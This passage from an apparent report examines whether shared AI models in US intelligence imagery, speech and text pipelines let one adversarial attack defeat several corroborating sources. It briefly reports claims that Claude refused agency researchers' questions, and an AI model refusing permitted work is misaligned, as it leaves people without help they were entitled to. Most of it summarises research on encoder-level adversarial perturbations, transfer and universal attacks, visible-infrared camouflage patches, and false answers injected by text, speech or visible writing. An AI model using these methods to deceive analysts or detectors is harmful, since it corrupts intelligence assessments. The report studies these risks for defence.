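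The training text raises a separate problem. Munsell wants to train the model on millions of past reports, analysts' notes and finished assessments, so old conclusions would affect how it interprets new images. If the United States had built such a model in 2002, the training data could have included Curveball's reports of mobile weapons plants. The model might then have matched a satellite image of ordinary lorries to "mobile production plant" partly because of those reports, and an analyst could have mistaken the match for support from imagery. This is an inference from how such models learn and would need testing on a real archive. Munsell does not discuss corroboration or deliberate attack.

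### Commercial models that agencies can adapt

Form C, in which several users retrain copies of one model, is easier to trace because companies advertise it. *Vantor adds Google Earth AI models to Tensorglobe for secure mission support* (Oxford, 2026) reported that Vantor, a satellite company formerly named Maxar Intelligence, will offer Google's imagery models on government networks with no outside connection, where customers can retrain them on their own data. *NGA taps Vantor for AI change detection from space* (Oxford, 2026) described Vantor's $5.3 million NGA contract to detect changes on the Earth's surface with models that work on both optical and radar images.

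NVIDIA has since released a common toolkit for this kind of work. *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* (Casterline, 2026) lists tools for adapting foundation models to specialised tasks with satellite data. Organisations exploring the toolkit include Leidos, a defence contractor, and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. None of these announcements names two agencies that have retrained the same model, but the releases make it easy for two agencies to do so without knowing about each other.

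### Speech, text and AI assistants

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and its Human Language Technology programme identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief says analysts use it to sort through millions of intercepts and focus on the relevant ones. In the quarry case, software like this would determine whether a linguist heard the man ask for diesel. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses large language models to summarise open-source material, and analysts can question it through a chatbot. The article does not name the models either system uses.

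The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years. According to the same article, it would help draft reports, find patterns and test conclusions. Ellis reported that analysts were already working out how to validate and cite AI-assisted findings. One open question is how much confidence to attach to them. An assistant that both summarises reports and tests the conclusions drawn from them is partly checking its own work, even if a different model processed each intelligence stream.

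Other agencies are building general assistants too. In August 2026, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies military intelligence to the Pentagon, was partway through a 90-day effort to build its first agency-wide AI platform. ExecutiveGov also reported that DIA was updating its ChatDIA tool to support AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The agency's chief AI officer considered how agents interact a tradecraft question that needed more work. Munsell welcomed GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to generative AI. Such a platform can give people in several disciplines the same model even if no one planned a shared pipeline.

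*How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a new CIA office that deals with companies and has already engaged with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The NSA planned to begin a reorganisation in October 2026 that includes a mission centre for AI. A presidential memorandum in June had ordered the agencies to buy AI faster and work more closely with industry. These changes give the agencies a similar list of models to choose from, though they won't necessarily choose the same one.

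Secrecy rules limit how much data the agencies can share. AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’* reported that Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA executive, doubts that the intelligence community as a whole is ready to pool raw information, partly because agencies must protect their sources. But two agencies can run copies of one model on separate networks without exchanging any documents, and a flaw in one copy, or an attack that works on it, may well affect the other.

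### Allies and China

There is much less public information about other countries. David Cattler, formerly NATO's assistant secretary general for intelligence and security, told AFCEA that the alliance's 32 members have 85 intelligence and security services between them. He worried about how the members would agree if each service used a different model and reached different conclusions from much the same data. Such disagreement would also be a sign that at least one model was wrong, and the members would lose that sign if every service used the same model. Cattler's scenario was hypothetical, so it is not evidence of what the services use now.

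For China, the closest public example is Aquila, a research model for satellite images from a team that includes a Wuhan company and the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping. It combines a CLIP-type image encoder with a language model based on Llama 3, which the American company Meta released. EIN Presswire's *Aquila gives satellites a smarter voice* (2026) lists only civilian uses, such as farming and disaster response, and mentions no intelligence work. Aquila still shows that models in rival countries can be built on the same base model. An opponent could also practise attacks on the public base model before trying them on an agency's version.

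### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government cut off Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers and the maker of the Claude models. In June 2024 the company had announced that it was the first to deploy frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose kind, on classified US government networks. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* says the Pentagon and national security agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025 Anthropic was one of four companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

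The Pentagon then sought access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of these, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations broke down. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, and made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws.

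Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a California judge found one of them to be unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked that court to reconsider in October, and 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In mid-November the appeals court's ruling still stood, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned contractors who rely on Anthropic's models that they faced legal risk and disruption.

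The Washington judges accepted that depending on Claude could be dangerous. The government had evidence that the model refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that FASCSA did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

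The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon had come to rely on a single supplier for some sensitive work, but weaker evidence that it could not manage without that supplier. By 1 May, nine weeks after the president's order, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, for its classified systems. The agreements do not show how quickly users got an adequate replacement. The former officials pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of what it could lose through the exclusion.

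Losing a model is a different failure from having one deceived. When a government bans a model or a supplier withdraws it, users know at once. Reports arrive late or not at all, and the reports they already have are as reliable as before. When an opponent deceives a model, *c* rises, but reports keep arriving on time and agree with one another. Extra suppliers directly remedy loss, but they reduce *c* only if different models process different streams and do not share the same flaws. An agency with eight suppliers could still run every stream on whichever model performs best.

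One part of the ruling concerns corrupted output. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The judges still found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A bad update from Anthropic or any other supplier that keeps updating its model, whether deliberate or accidental, would reach every stream that uses the model.

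### What is not public

Sorting the known systems into the three forms leaves many blanks.

| System | Material | Status in late 2026 | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGA Maven | Imagery | In wide use | Not known |
| NGA multimodal models | Several image types, possibly text and signals metadata | In development | A or B |
| Munsell's embedding model | Several image types, map data, text | Proposal | B, or A if it fuses everything |
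| Google models offered by Vantor | Imagery | On offer to government customers | C, if several agencies retrain them |
| NSA Human Language Technology | Intercepted speech and text | In use | Not known |
| CIA OSIRIS | Open-source text | In use | Not known |
| CIA "co-workers" | Reports and large datasets | Planned | A, if one model handles all the material |
| ChatDIA and GenAI.mil | Staff queries and documents | In use, with ChatDIA being updated | Not known |
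| Claude on classified networks | Intelligence analysis and planning | Pentagon excluding it | Not known |

The biggest gap in the public record is whether any agency runs one encoder across disciplines. NGA comes closest publicly, because its leaders talk about using several disciplines and its officials want multimodal tools. But a "multimodal" system could be a single model or several models whose results appear on one screen, and only the single model would create the common-mode risk at the encoder. The agencies also haven't published which pretrained models their speech and text tools use, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's translations and the CIA's summaries come from related models. A shared encoder would probably be classified, so the lack of public evidence for one is only weak evidence that none exists.

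## Can one altered input mislead every task built on the same encoder?

Suppose an agency builds several tools on one image encoder. In the quarry case, the vehicle detector, the archive search and the caption writer would all start from the same embedding of the photograph. An opponent who alters the photograph so that the encoder produces the wrong embedding misleads all three at once, along with any tool the agency later builds on that encoder, and doesn't need to know what the tools do.

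One altered input can very reliably mislead different tools built on the same public encoder when the attacker has a copy of the encoder and the tools use it unchanged. The attack is much less reliable when a tool's developers have retrained the encoder. The main experiments altered image and sound files, not real scenes.

### Why the attacker can ignore the task

If two inputs have the same embedding e = θ(x), each task head φ gives both the same answer y = φ(e). An attacker can therefore design the altered input using only the encoder θ.

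The attacker minimizes 1 − cos(θ(*x* + δ), θ(*t*)), which does not depend on φ. The only constraint is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed limit. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 16 steps, written 16/255, which leaves the picture looking much the same to a person.

The attack can work even on tools that would not accept the target as an input. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility app that takes pictures and describes them aloud. The app accepts no text, but an attacker can still choose a sentence as the target and give the app a picture whose embedding is close to the sentence's embedding.

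In practice the altered embedding lands near the target instead of exactly on it, and a task might be insensitive to the change. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, looked at this for vision-language models, in which an image encoder feeds a language model that writes the answer. Between the two sits a connecting layer. If that layer is a single matrix *W*, and the attack changes the encoder's output by Δ, then

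size of the change reaching the language model ≥ σ_min(*W*) × size of Δ,

where σ_min(*W*) is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a change. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model, they measured it at about 0.6. A connecting layer like that can shrink the disturbance by 40% at most and cannot cancel it. The proof guarantees that something wrong arrives at the language model, though it gives no guarantee about what the model then writes.

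Mei and colleagues attacked only the image encoder, altering pictures within a limit of 4/255 to push its output away from the original without choosing a target. Across three vision-language models, the average score on the altered pictures fell by 94.5% for captioning, 75.7% for questions about text in the picture, and 45.2% for general questions about the picture. So one altered picture damaged every task, but by very different amounts. Mei and colleagues think a model answering a question relies more on the wording of the question and less on the picture, and their measurements of the models' internal attention fit that explanation. For the same reason, a tool that combines a picture with other material might be less affected by this kind of attack.

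An attack that ignores the task can do less damage to a given task than one designed for that task. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a conventional attack that used the whole model and targeted general questions cut accuracy from 74.5 to 25.3, while an attack on the encoder alone cut it to 38.4. But the encoder attack lowered the captioning score by 94%, compared with 49% for the conventional attack. An opponent may prefer the specialised attack when they know exactly which tool matters, but will otherwise prefer to attack the encoder.

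A CLIP-type encoder produces one summary vector for the whole picture and a separate vector for each small patch. Classification uses the summary vector, whereas vision-language models mostly use the patch vectors. When Mei and colleagues attacked only the summary vector, LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 to 25.5, compared with 7.1 when they attacked the patch vectors. An attacker who targets the wrong output can therefore still do most of the damage, at least in captioning.

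### Forged matches closer than genuine ones

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that aim for a specific wrong answer, which are more useful for deception than attacks that only degrade performance. They attacked ImageBind, whose inputs include pictures, text, sound and thermal images, and AudioCLIP, which handles pictures, text and sound. For each test they took 100 inputs, assigned each a random wrong target, and built the attack with full access to the encoder but no access to the tasks. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced the attacker's chosen answer.

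| Task | Encoder | Unaltered inputs with the right answer | Altered inputs with the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a picture | ImageBind | 67% | 100% |
| Label a picture | AudioCLIP | 27% | 100% |
| Label a sound | ImageBind | 23% | 100% |
| Find the caption for a sound | ImageBind | 13% | 99% |
| Label a thermal image "person" or "street" | ImageBind | 68% | 100% |
| Generate a picture from the embedding | ImageBind | 42% | 64% |

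The encoders matched altered pictures to the attacker's labels more reliably than they matched genuine pictures to the correct ones, because the altered pictures were closer to their labels. A genuine picture and its own label had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 in ImageBind and 0.14 in AudioCLIP. Changing each pixel by a single brightness step raised the similarity between the altered pictures and their false labels to 0.57 and 0.36, and over 90% of the ImageBind pictures took the attacker's label. At 16 steps, the similarities were 0.96 and 0.78. Contrastive training requires only that a matched pair be closer than mismatched ones, so genuine pairs can stay fairly far apart, and an attacker can make an altered picture match a false label much more closely.

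The forged quarry photograph could distort a search as well as a label. If an analyst searched an archive for "drilling rig" and the software ranked pictures by similarity, the forgery could rank above real photographs of drilling rigs. Software that displayed similarity as a measure of confidence would then show the forgery as the more certain match.

A defender could flag a similarity of 0.96 as suspicious, since genuine pairs average 0.29, but an attacker can stop before the match becomes that close. In another test, Zhang and colleagues could only submit inputs to ImageBind and look at the embeddings it returned. They stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the labelling task. The attack succeeded on 98% of pictures, with an average similarity of 0.26, slightly below that of genuine pairs.

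The weaker forgeries worked on fewer tasks, however. Pictures generated from their embeddings almost never matched the attacker's target. After the attackers used 100,000 queries on each picture, the similarity rose to 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures matched. Labelling is easy to fool because the input only has to be closer to one label than to the others on the list. Fooling a task that generates text or images seems to require a closer forgery, so an attack that changes the detector's label may still leave the caption right, and an analyst who compares the two could notice.

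One experiment resembled an intelligence task. Zhang and colleagues altered thermal images of street scenes so that their embeddings moved towards that of the text "A criminal with a gun". PandaGPT, a language model that works on ImageBind embeddings, then described the images. Another language model judged that 68% of these descriptions mentioned something unsafe, compared with none for the unaltered images. Because PandaGPT handles thermal embeddings badly, they passed the thermal images through the ordinary image encoder.

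If the detector, the search and the caption writer all find drilling rigs in the quarry, the analyst still has only one report, as the two commands did when they relied on one Maven detection.

### Building the attack on someone else's encoder

An agency is unlikely to give an opponent its encoder, but the opponent can build the attack on public substitute models and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on a model it was not built for.

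Zhang and colleagues built their attacks on two public versions of CLIP, which they used as substitutes for the models they were targeting. One was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to each other. The other was a ResNet, an older design that passes small filters over the picture. Attacks built on the transformer succeeded on 100% of pictures against ImageBind, which also uses a transformer, and on 1% against AudioCLIP, which uses a ResNet. Attacks built on the ResNet succeeded on 88% against AudioCLIP and 0% against ImageBind. Attacks built on both together succeeded on 100% against ImageBind and 90% against AudioCLIP.

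The 90% applies only to a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, which its developers had released for compatibility with CLIP and which probably stayed close to CLIP's embedding space. The attacks did not transfer to the fully fine-tuned version. ImageBind instead kept CLIP's embedding space and fitted its other modalities into it, so the space was still the one the attacker expected.

Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon, was a harder target because Amazon does not publish its design. Only 3% of the attacks built on substitutes worked on it directly. Refining them with about 18,000 queries to Titan per picture raised the success rate to 42%, at a cost of roughly a dollar a picture at Amazon's prices. The test used only 50 pictures. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Titan is partly based on CLIP, but say the method may also work on unrelated encoders.

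Those attacks have to be made afresh for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to many different pictures. According to *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), AdvCLIP, published in 2023, was the first such pattern aimed at CLIP. Huang and colleagues tested AdvCLIP's published patterns on nine encoders with eight sets of pictures, and the encoders lost only about 3% of their accuracy. AdvCLIP's designers had assumed an attacker with some knowledge of the target, so this test was harder than the one they had planned for.

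Huang and colleagues built their own pattern using a pool of up to 64 public CLIP encoders, concentrating at each step on the ones it fooled least. They tested it on nine encoders outside the pool, which came from several developers and had been trained with different methods. The attack aimed for any wrong answer rather than a particular one, and they measured success as the share of normal performance lost, so 75% success means that accuracy fell to a quarter of its former level. On labelling, the average loss was 48% with one encoder in the pool, 69% with 16, 74% with 32 and only 76% with 64. A single pattern could remove most of the test encoders' accuracy, on average, on pictures that had not been used to make it.

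The losses were smaller further downstream. Adding the same pattern to pictures reduced the performance of four vision-language models on captioning and question answering by between 4% and 67%, with BLIP2 losing the most and MiniGPT-4 the least. Untargeted damage may be enough for an opponent who only wants to hide a battery, since an unreadable picture raises no alarm, though it might look odd if pictures of one area kept producing nonsense. Huang and colleagues also made targeted versions of the pattern, and they show one steering a model towards a description the attacker chose.

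The pattern's appearance hints at where shared weaknesses come from. Patterns built on encoders trained on overhead images looked like overhead images, and Huang and colleagues link the patterns closely to the encoders' pre-training data. If they are right, two encoders with separate code could share a weakness because their developers collected much the same images.

### Models that interpret overhead pictures

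Most of these tests used everyday photographs. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that interpret overhead images, making it the closest public test to the satellite stream. It used 500 pairs of images from two public collections, UCM and SIRI-WHU, with each pair showing different types of land. The researchers altered one image in each pair so that a model would describe the other. They built every attack on five CLIP encoders, without access to the models under attack, and limited the alteration to 16/255. A language model compared the two descriptions, and an attack succeeded if the similarity score exceeded 0.5.

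| Model | Kind | UCM picture described as SIRI-WHU picture | SIRI-WHU picture described as UCM picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | General, open | 88% | 88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | General, open | 73% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General, open | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | General, closed | 50% | 71% |
| GeoChat | Overhead pictures | 72% | 75% |
| TeoChat | Overhead pictures | 71% | 73% |

Unaltered pictures never passed the test by accident. In one example, a residential area turned into a car park, down to the cars.

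Specialisation gave little protection. GeoChat and TeoChat, both built for overhead images, did about as badly as the general models at captioning, and Fu and colleagues found them more vulnerable than those models at classification.

Older success rates may understate the current risk. Against GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, an earlier method succeeded only 9% and 18% of the time on the two tests, while the new method reached 50% and 71% with the same five substitutes. An agency that tested its tools against last year's attacks could therefore have a badly outdated assessment. The new method's combination of parts mattered more than any single part, since versions with either of its two main components removed still reached 37% and 42% on the harder test.

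Even the lower GPT-5-mini figure is well above Titan's 3%, but the two tests measured different things. The Titan attack succeeded only if the attacker's exact label became the closest match in a list. The attack on GPT-5-mini only had to produce a description that a judge rated as similar enough, and it used more substitutes. The pictures were also small, at 224 pixels on each side, and one type of land filled most of the frame. A launcher may occupy a tiny part of a satellite scene, so an attack on the whole scene might fail to disguise it, or might succeed more easily because there is so little to disguise.

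### Retrained copies

So far, the attacked tools have mostly used a CLIP-type encoder with little change. The evidence favors the defender more in form C, where offices retrain their copies.

*Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the original CLIP with DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from CLIP. An attack built on CLIP cut CLIP's performance at matching pictures with text by 99.8%, but cut the detector's accuracy by only 15.8%. An attack built on the detector defeated the detector completely, but cut CLIP's performance by 9%. The two models shared a ResNet design and a common origin, but this was not enough to make the attacks carry over.

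Attacking both models at once still ruined the detector's performance but reduced CLIP's by only 15.7%. Liu and colleagues found that the changes that harm one model often point in a different direction from those that harm the other, and that the detector's direction tends to dominate. They therefore attacked in stages, using most of the permitted change on the detector and the rest on CLIP. This reduced CLIP's performance by 99.5% and the detector's by 78.8%, within half the limit that most of the other studies allowed.

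In the quarry example, an opponent with only the public CLIP might have little effect on a detector that the imagery agency had retrained from it. An opponent who also obtained the detector could probably mislead both models with one picture. Keeping the detector secret therefore gives some protection, as long as the agency has changed it enough. The AudioCLIP result supports this, because that attack also failed once retraining had gone far enough. A backdoor planted in the original model before anyone copies it is a different danger, because its designer can try to make it survive retraining.

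Developers can also retrain an encoder to resist attacks by showing it altered pictures during training. Mei and colleagues tested two encoders hardened this way, TeCoA and FARE, alongside the standard CLIP they came from. Attacks built on standard CLIP cut LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 3.7 when LLaVA used that encoder, but left it almost unchanged when LLaVA used either hardened version. Hardening also lowered the score on unaltered pictures, to 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA, so the agency would lose roughly 11% or 24% of captioning quality even if it were never attacked.

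Hardening also had a drawback in the same experiment, since attacks built on the hardened encoders transferred much better to models with different encoders than attacks built on the standard one. An attack made on FARE lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 8.9, while one made on standard CLIP lowered it only to 55.2. Attacks from standard CLIP reduced the performance of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 by about 5%, while attacks from FARE reduced it by 27% and 33%, respectively. Mei and colleagues explain that a hardened encoder ignores superficial noise, so the attacker has to find changes that disturb the meaning of the picture more deeply, and other models are sensitive to those too.

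A public hardened encoder therefore protects its users only partly, and it also gives opponents better material for building attacks. When the attacker had access to FARE itself, LLaVA's score with FARE still fell by about half. Huang and colleagues add that hardening an encoder against one type of change does not make it robust to others, such as a visible patch that covers part of the picture.

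### Filters in front of the encoder

Some defences alter the input rather than the encoder. JPEG compression, for example, removes fine detail, including much of the attacker's change. When Zhang and colleagues compressed their altered pictures, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 5% for ImageBind and to 27% for AudioCLIP. When they redesigned the attacks to account for compression, the success rates on compressed pictures rose again to 88% and 94%.

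Another filter compares a picture with slightly changed copies of itself, such as blurred, mirrored or recoloured versions. These changes barely move a genuine picture's embedding but shift a fragile forgery's embedding a lot. In ImageBind, the average similarity between original and copies was 0.88 for genuine pictures and 0.37 for fragile forgeries, a gap wide enough to separate them well. But forgeries made to survive compression scored 0.78, and their range overlapped with that of genuine pictures. The defender could still set a strict threshold and accept more false alarms. The filter compares the picture only with copies of itself, not with the intercepted call or the posts.

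A mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size moves the embedding far would be stronger. Zhang and colleagues know of no multimodal encoder with such a guarantee, and they doubt that the size limit could be set well. They found one change larger than 30% of the brightness range that left a picture looking the same to a person, and a smaller change that made it visibly different. A limit low enough to exclude the smaller change would also exclude the larger one, so an attacker could still use large changes that people don't notice.

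### From an image file to a quarry

All of these attacks assume that the opponent can set the value of each pixel or sound sample, which is more realistic for some streams than others.

The agency's own satellite takes the photograph of the quarry, so the opponent has no access to the file. He has to change the scene itself, without knowing the exact angle, light or haze. A change of a few brightness steps would probably be lost in that variation. Someone who had broken into the agency's systems could alter the file, but deleting or replacing it would be simpler and require no knowledge of encoders. The call is an intermediate case, because the opponent can play any sound he likes into a telephone, but the network compresses it before anyone intercepts it. The audio experiments altered recordings directly.

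Open-source material, such as the local posts, may be the stream most vulnerable to these attacks. An opponent who uploads a picture to a messaging channel controls every pixel until the service compresses the file, and the rebuilt attacks survived JPEG compression most of the time. A resident's genuine photograph would be safe unless the opponent got hold of it first.

The opponent also lacks feedback. The 42% success rate against Titan took thousands of queries to Titan, and no agency will let an opponent query its classified encoder. If the agency bought a commercial model and left it unchanged, the opponent can buy access to the same model and practise on it. Otherwise he has to guess which public models resemble the agency's, build an attack on several of them, and use it without learning whether it worked.

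Suppose the opponent manages it anyway for the photograph alone. He uses the attack at one hidden battery in four, and it works 70% of the time, about the best rate that Fu and colleagues achieved against GPT-5-mini. The image stream's miss rate then rises from 10% to about 26%. If the call and the posts still fail independently, the chance that all three streams miss a battery rises from 0.1% to 0.26%. In the earlier example, where the attack worked on pictures, speech and text together, that chance was about 25%. An altered photograph seriously harms corroboration only if several reports rely on it or if the opponent can do the same to the other streams.

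## Can one attack reach imagery, audio, text and radio signals?

If an opponent misleads only the image stream, the intercepted call and the local posts can still reveal the battery in the quarry. To hide it reliably, he has to corrupt several streams at once. Whether one attack can do that depends on what counts as one attack.

In a one-object attack, the opponent places one object, such as a specially shaped board, where two sensors observe it, and it fools both. In a one-message attack, the same false content reaches a model through several channels, such as typed text, speech and writing visible in a picture. In a one-method attack, the opponent uses one technique to build a separate alteration for each stream, all aimed at the same wrong answer.

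Researchers have made versions of all three work on public models. None of the experiments described below produced one alteration that corrupted imagery, speech, text and radio signals together, and the evidence on radio signals is the thinnest.

### Why a pixel change stays in the picture

The perturbation δ that an attacker adds to an input must have the same form as that input, so a δ made for an overhead picture cannot be added to speech, text or a radio signal. The overhead pictures in Fu and colleagues' tests had 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. Telephone speech is typically a sequence of 8,000 numbers a second, and a post is a string of characters. A receiver records a raw radio signal as pairs of numbers, called I/Q samples, which together give the wave's strength and phase at each instant. It may record more than 100 million pairs a second.

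Physical attacks have the same limit. Painting a launcher changes the sunlight it reflects, but has no effect on what a man says into a telephone or the pulses the battery's radar transmits.

A shared model doesn't remove the limit, because it processes inputs only after each sensor has recorded its own. In form A the photograph and the call pass through the same model, and in form B their embeddings lie in the same space, but changing the photograph's embedding doesn't change the call's. In form C no single model processes both streams. A model that answers a question from several streams at once is an exception, since one false stream can make the joint answer wrong. To make separate reports wrong together, the opponent needs something that can enter every stream.

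### One object, two cameras

A printed pattern that fools a detector using an ordinary camera usually has no effect on a thermal infrared camera, which records heat. A change in heat, in turn, doesn't show up in visible light. Combining the two cameras therefore defeats many attacks, much as Munsell argued about camouflage.

In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) chose to manipulate shape because both ordinary and thermal cameras register it. They attached patches of aerogel, which looks white to an ordinary camera and blocks body heat from a thermal one, to a pedestrian's clothes. A search program adjusted the outline of the patches until both the visible-light and infrared detectors failed to find the person.

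They first simulated the attack on 120 test images in which the detectors had found the pedestrian with high confidence. They counted it as successful when both the visible and infrared versions of a detector missed the person. This happened in 88 images (73.33%) for a detector design called YOLOv3 and in 83 (69.17%) for another called Faster R-CNN. An agency would need this kind of joint failure rate to estimate *c* under attack. Circles, squares and other ordinary shapes of the same size succeeded in only about 5% of images.

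The patches also worked on real people in front of cameras. The success rate was 73.5% with the camera four metres away and directly in front, but fell to 46.5% when the camera was 30 degrees to one side and to 57% outdoors.

The researchers had to design the attack to make both detectors fail. When their program was set to reduce the sum of the two detectors' scores, the joint success rate was 51%. It reached 73% only when the program targeted whichever detector was harder to fool at each step. The program also needed the detectors' confidence scores for thousands of candidate shapes, and no agency would supply those scores.

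This attack did not need a shared backbone. Each camera had its own detector, which the search treated as a separate obstacle. But the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from a common origin, because the researchers started with official pretrained weights and retrained them. If the visible and infrared detectors started from the same weights, they were an example of form C.

The later journal version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), reports success rates above 80% and extends the method to vehicles. It notes that earlier attempts to fool a camera and a laser scanner with one object on a car roof had worked only in simulation.

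A newer attack, *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), uses colour instead of shape. Dark and light areas of a printed board absorb different amounts of sunlight, so a colour pattern also produces a heat pattern. The researchers trained a small model to predict the heat pattern from the colours, then searched for a design that misled detectors in both visible and thermal images. The targets were vehicles seen from drones. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science.

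The patch removed between 57.5% and 74.6% of detections across four detectors and four image collections. On one collection, the YOLOv5 detector lost 69% of its detections in visible images and 74% in infrared ones. If both figures cover the same vehicles, the detector lost between 43% and 69% of them in both types of image. A version of the patch designed without the heat model removed 41% of the visible detections and only 21% of the infrared ones.

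Long and colleagues also provide better evidence that the attack doesn't depend on a particular model. Patches they built to fool one detector still removed 45% to 57% of detections when tested on another. All the detectors had learned from the same collections of vehicle pictures, though, so they were not fully independent.

At the quarry, these results weaken the case for treating an optical picture and a thermal picture as separate checks when software reads both. Buying the two detectors from different suppliers might not help much, because the opponent's board would appear in both pictures. A person checking the pictures would still help, since the launcher remains plainly visible with a coloured board on its roof. Distance would also help, as the coloured boards were 1.2 metres across and worked at up to about 100 metres. In a satellite picture with 30-centimetre pixels, such a board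 would cover about four pixels by four. The heat pattern comes from sunlight, so it should also fade at night, when thermal images matter most. Neither study tested radar, and a board on a roof cannot affect the intercepted call or the posts.

### One false message in several channels

Words can enter more streams than an object can, because they can appear in a post, a telephone call or a photograph of a sign. In a typographic attack, misleading words in a picture change a model's answer about that picture.

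Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) extended the idea to speech in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*. For each question about a video, they chose a wrong answer and delivered it as typed text in the model's prompt, as a synthetic voice mixed into the soundtrack, or as writing on the video frames. They needed no access to the models' internal workings. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the attacker's answer in WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. The "no attack" column is above zero because a model sometimes picks that wrong answer without an attack.

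| Model | No attack | Typed text | Speech | Visible writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18% | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 15% | 37% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10% | 54% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 10% | 47% | 32% | 41% |

The message worked in every channel, but the most effective channel depended on the model. On these questions, the false message stated the answer. In a second set, MMA-Bench, it only named a wrong object. There it succeeded 12% of the time or less against the Gemini models in every channel, but 24% to 72% of the time against Qwen2.5-Omni.

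These differences are evidence against full common-mode failure. If every message that worked in one channel also worked in the others, each model's three rates would be equal. On the MMA-Bench questions about sound, typed text misled Qwen2.5-Omni 72% of the time and speech misled it 35% of the time, so on at least 37% of those questions the false answer worked when typed but not when spoken.

However, the rates leave a lot of room for partial common-mode failure. Chen and Ghadiyaram did not report how often all three versions succeeded on the same question. For Qwen2.5-Omni on WorldSense, the figures in the table are consistent with a joint rate anywhere from 11% to 61%, and it would be 34% if the channels failed independently. An agency interested in corroboration would need the joint rate more than the three separate rates.

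Their text and speech figures also illustrate a more general finding that attacks written as text can carry over to audio in models that handle both.

The wording of the message mattered more than the presence of extra sound. Random speech left Qwen2.5-Omni's answers almost unchanged. When the voice gave only the letter of the wrong option, the model gave the attacker's answer 23% of the time. Reading out the whole option raised this to 64%, and a short phrase written for the purpose by another language model raised it to 82%. The attacker must know the question to write any of these targeted messages. An opponent rarely knows what an agency will ask its model, though some questions, such as "what are these vehicles?", are fairly easy to guess.

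A related test resembles the sorting that agencies do before an analyst looks at anything. Qwen2.5-Omni had to decide whether online videos were harmful, and it flagged only 26% of the harmful ones even without interference. When a voice on the soundtrack described the video as safe and told the model to answer "harmless", that fell to 8%. The voice also made the model less likely to flag harmless videos by mistake, so it seems to push every answer toward "harmless". In a sorting system, that would still be enough to keep a harmful video from reaching the analyst.

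Two channels giving the same false answer often misled models more than one did. On MMA-Bench questions about what the video showed, false speech alone misled Qwen2.5-Omni 24% of the time and false visible writing alone 50%, but both together misled it 83% of the time. The effect was much weaker in the stronger models. On the same questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the attacker's answer 2.6% of the time, whether the writing appeared alone or with speech.

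How far this matters for the quarry depends partly on how the agency shares its models. Form A is directly exposed, since one model interprets words in every channel. One clue about form B comes from PandaGPT, which works on ImageBind embeddings. It gave the attacker's answer 25% of the time without the false speech and 26% with it. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to poor speech recognition rather than resistance to the attack. A spoken message cannot influence a model through an encoder that recognises the sound of an engine but not the meaning of a sentence. In form C, once software has transcribed the call, a spoken message could still reach a language model related to the one that reads the posts.

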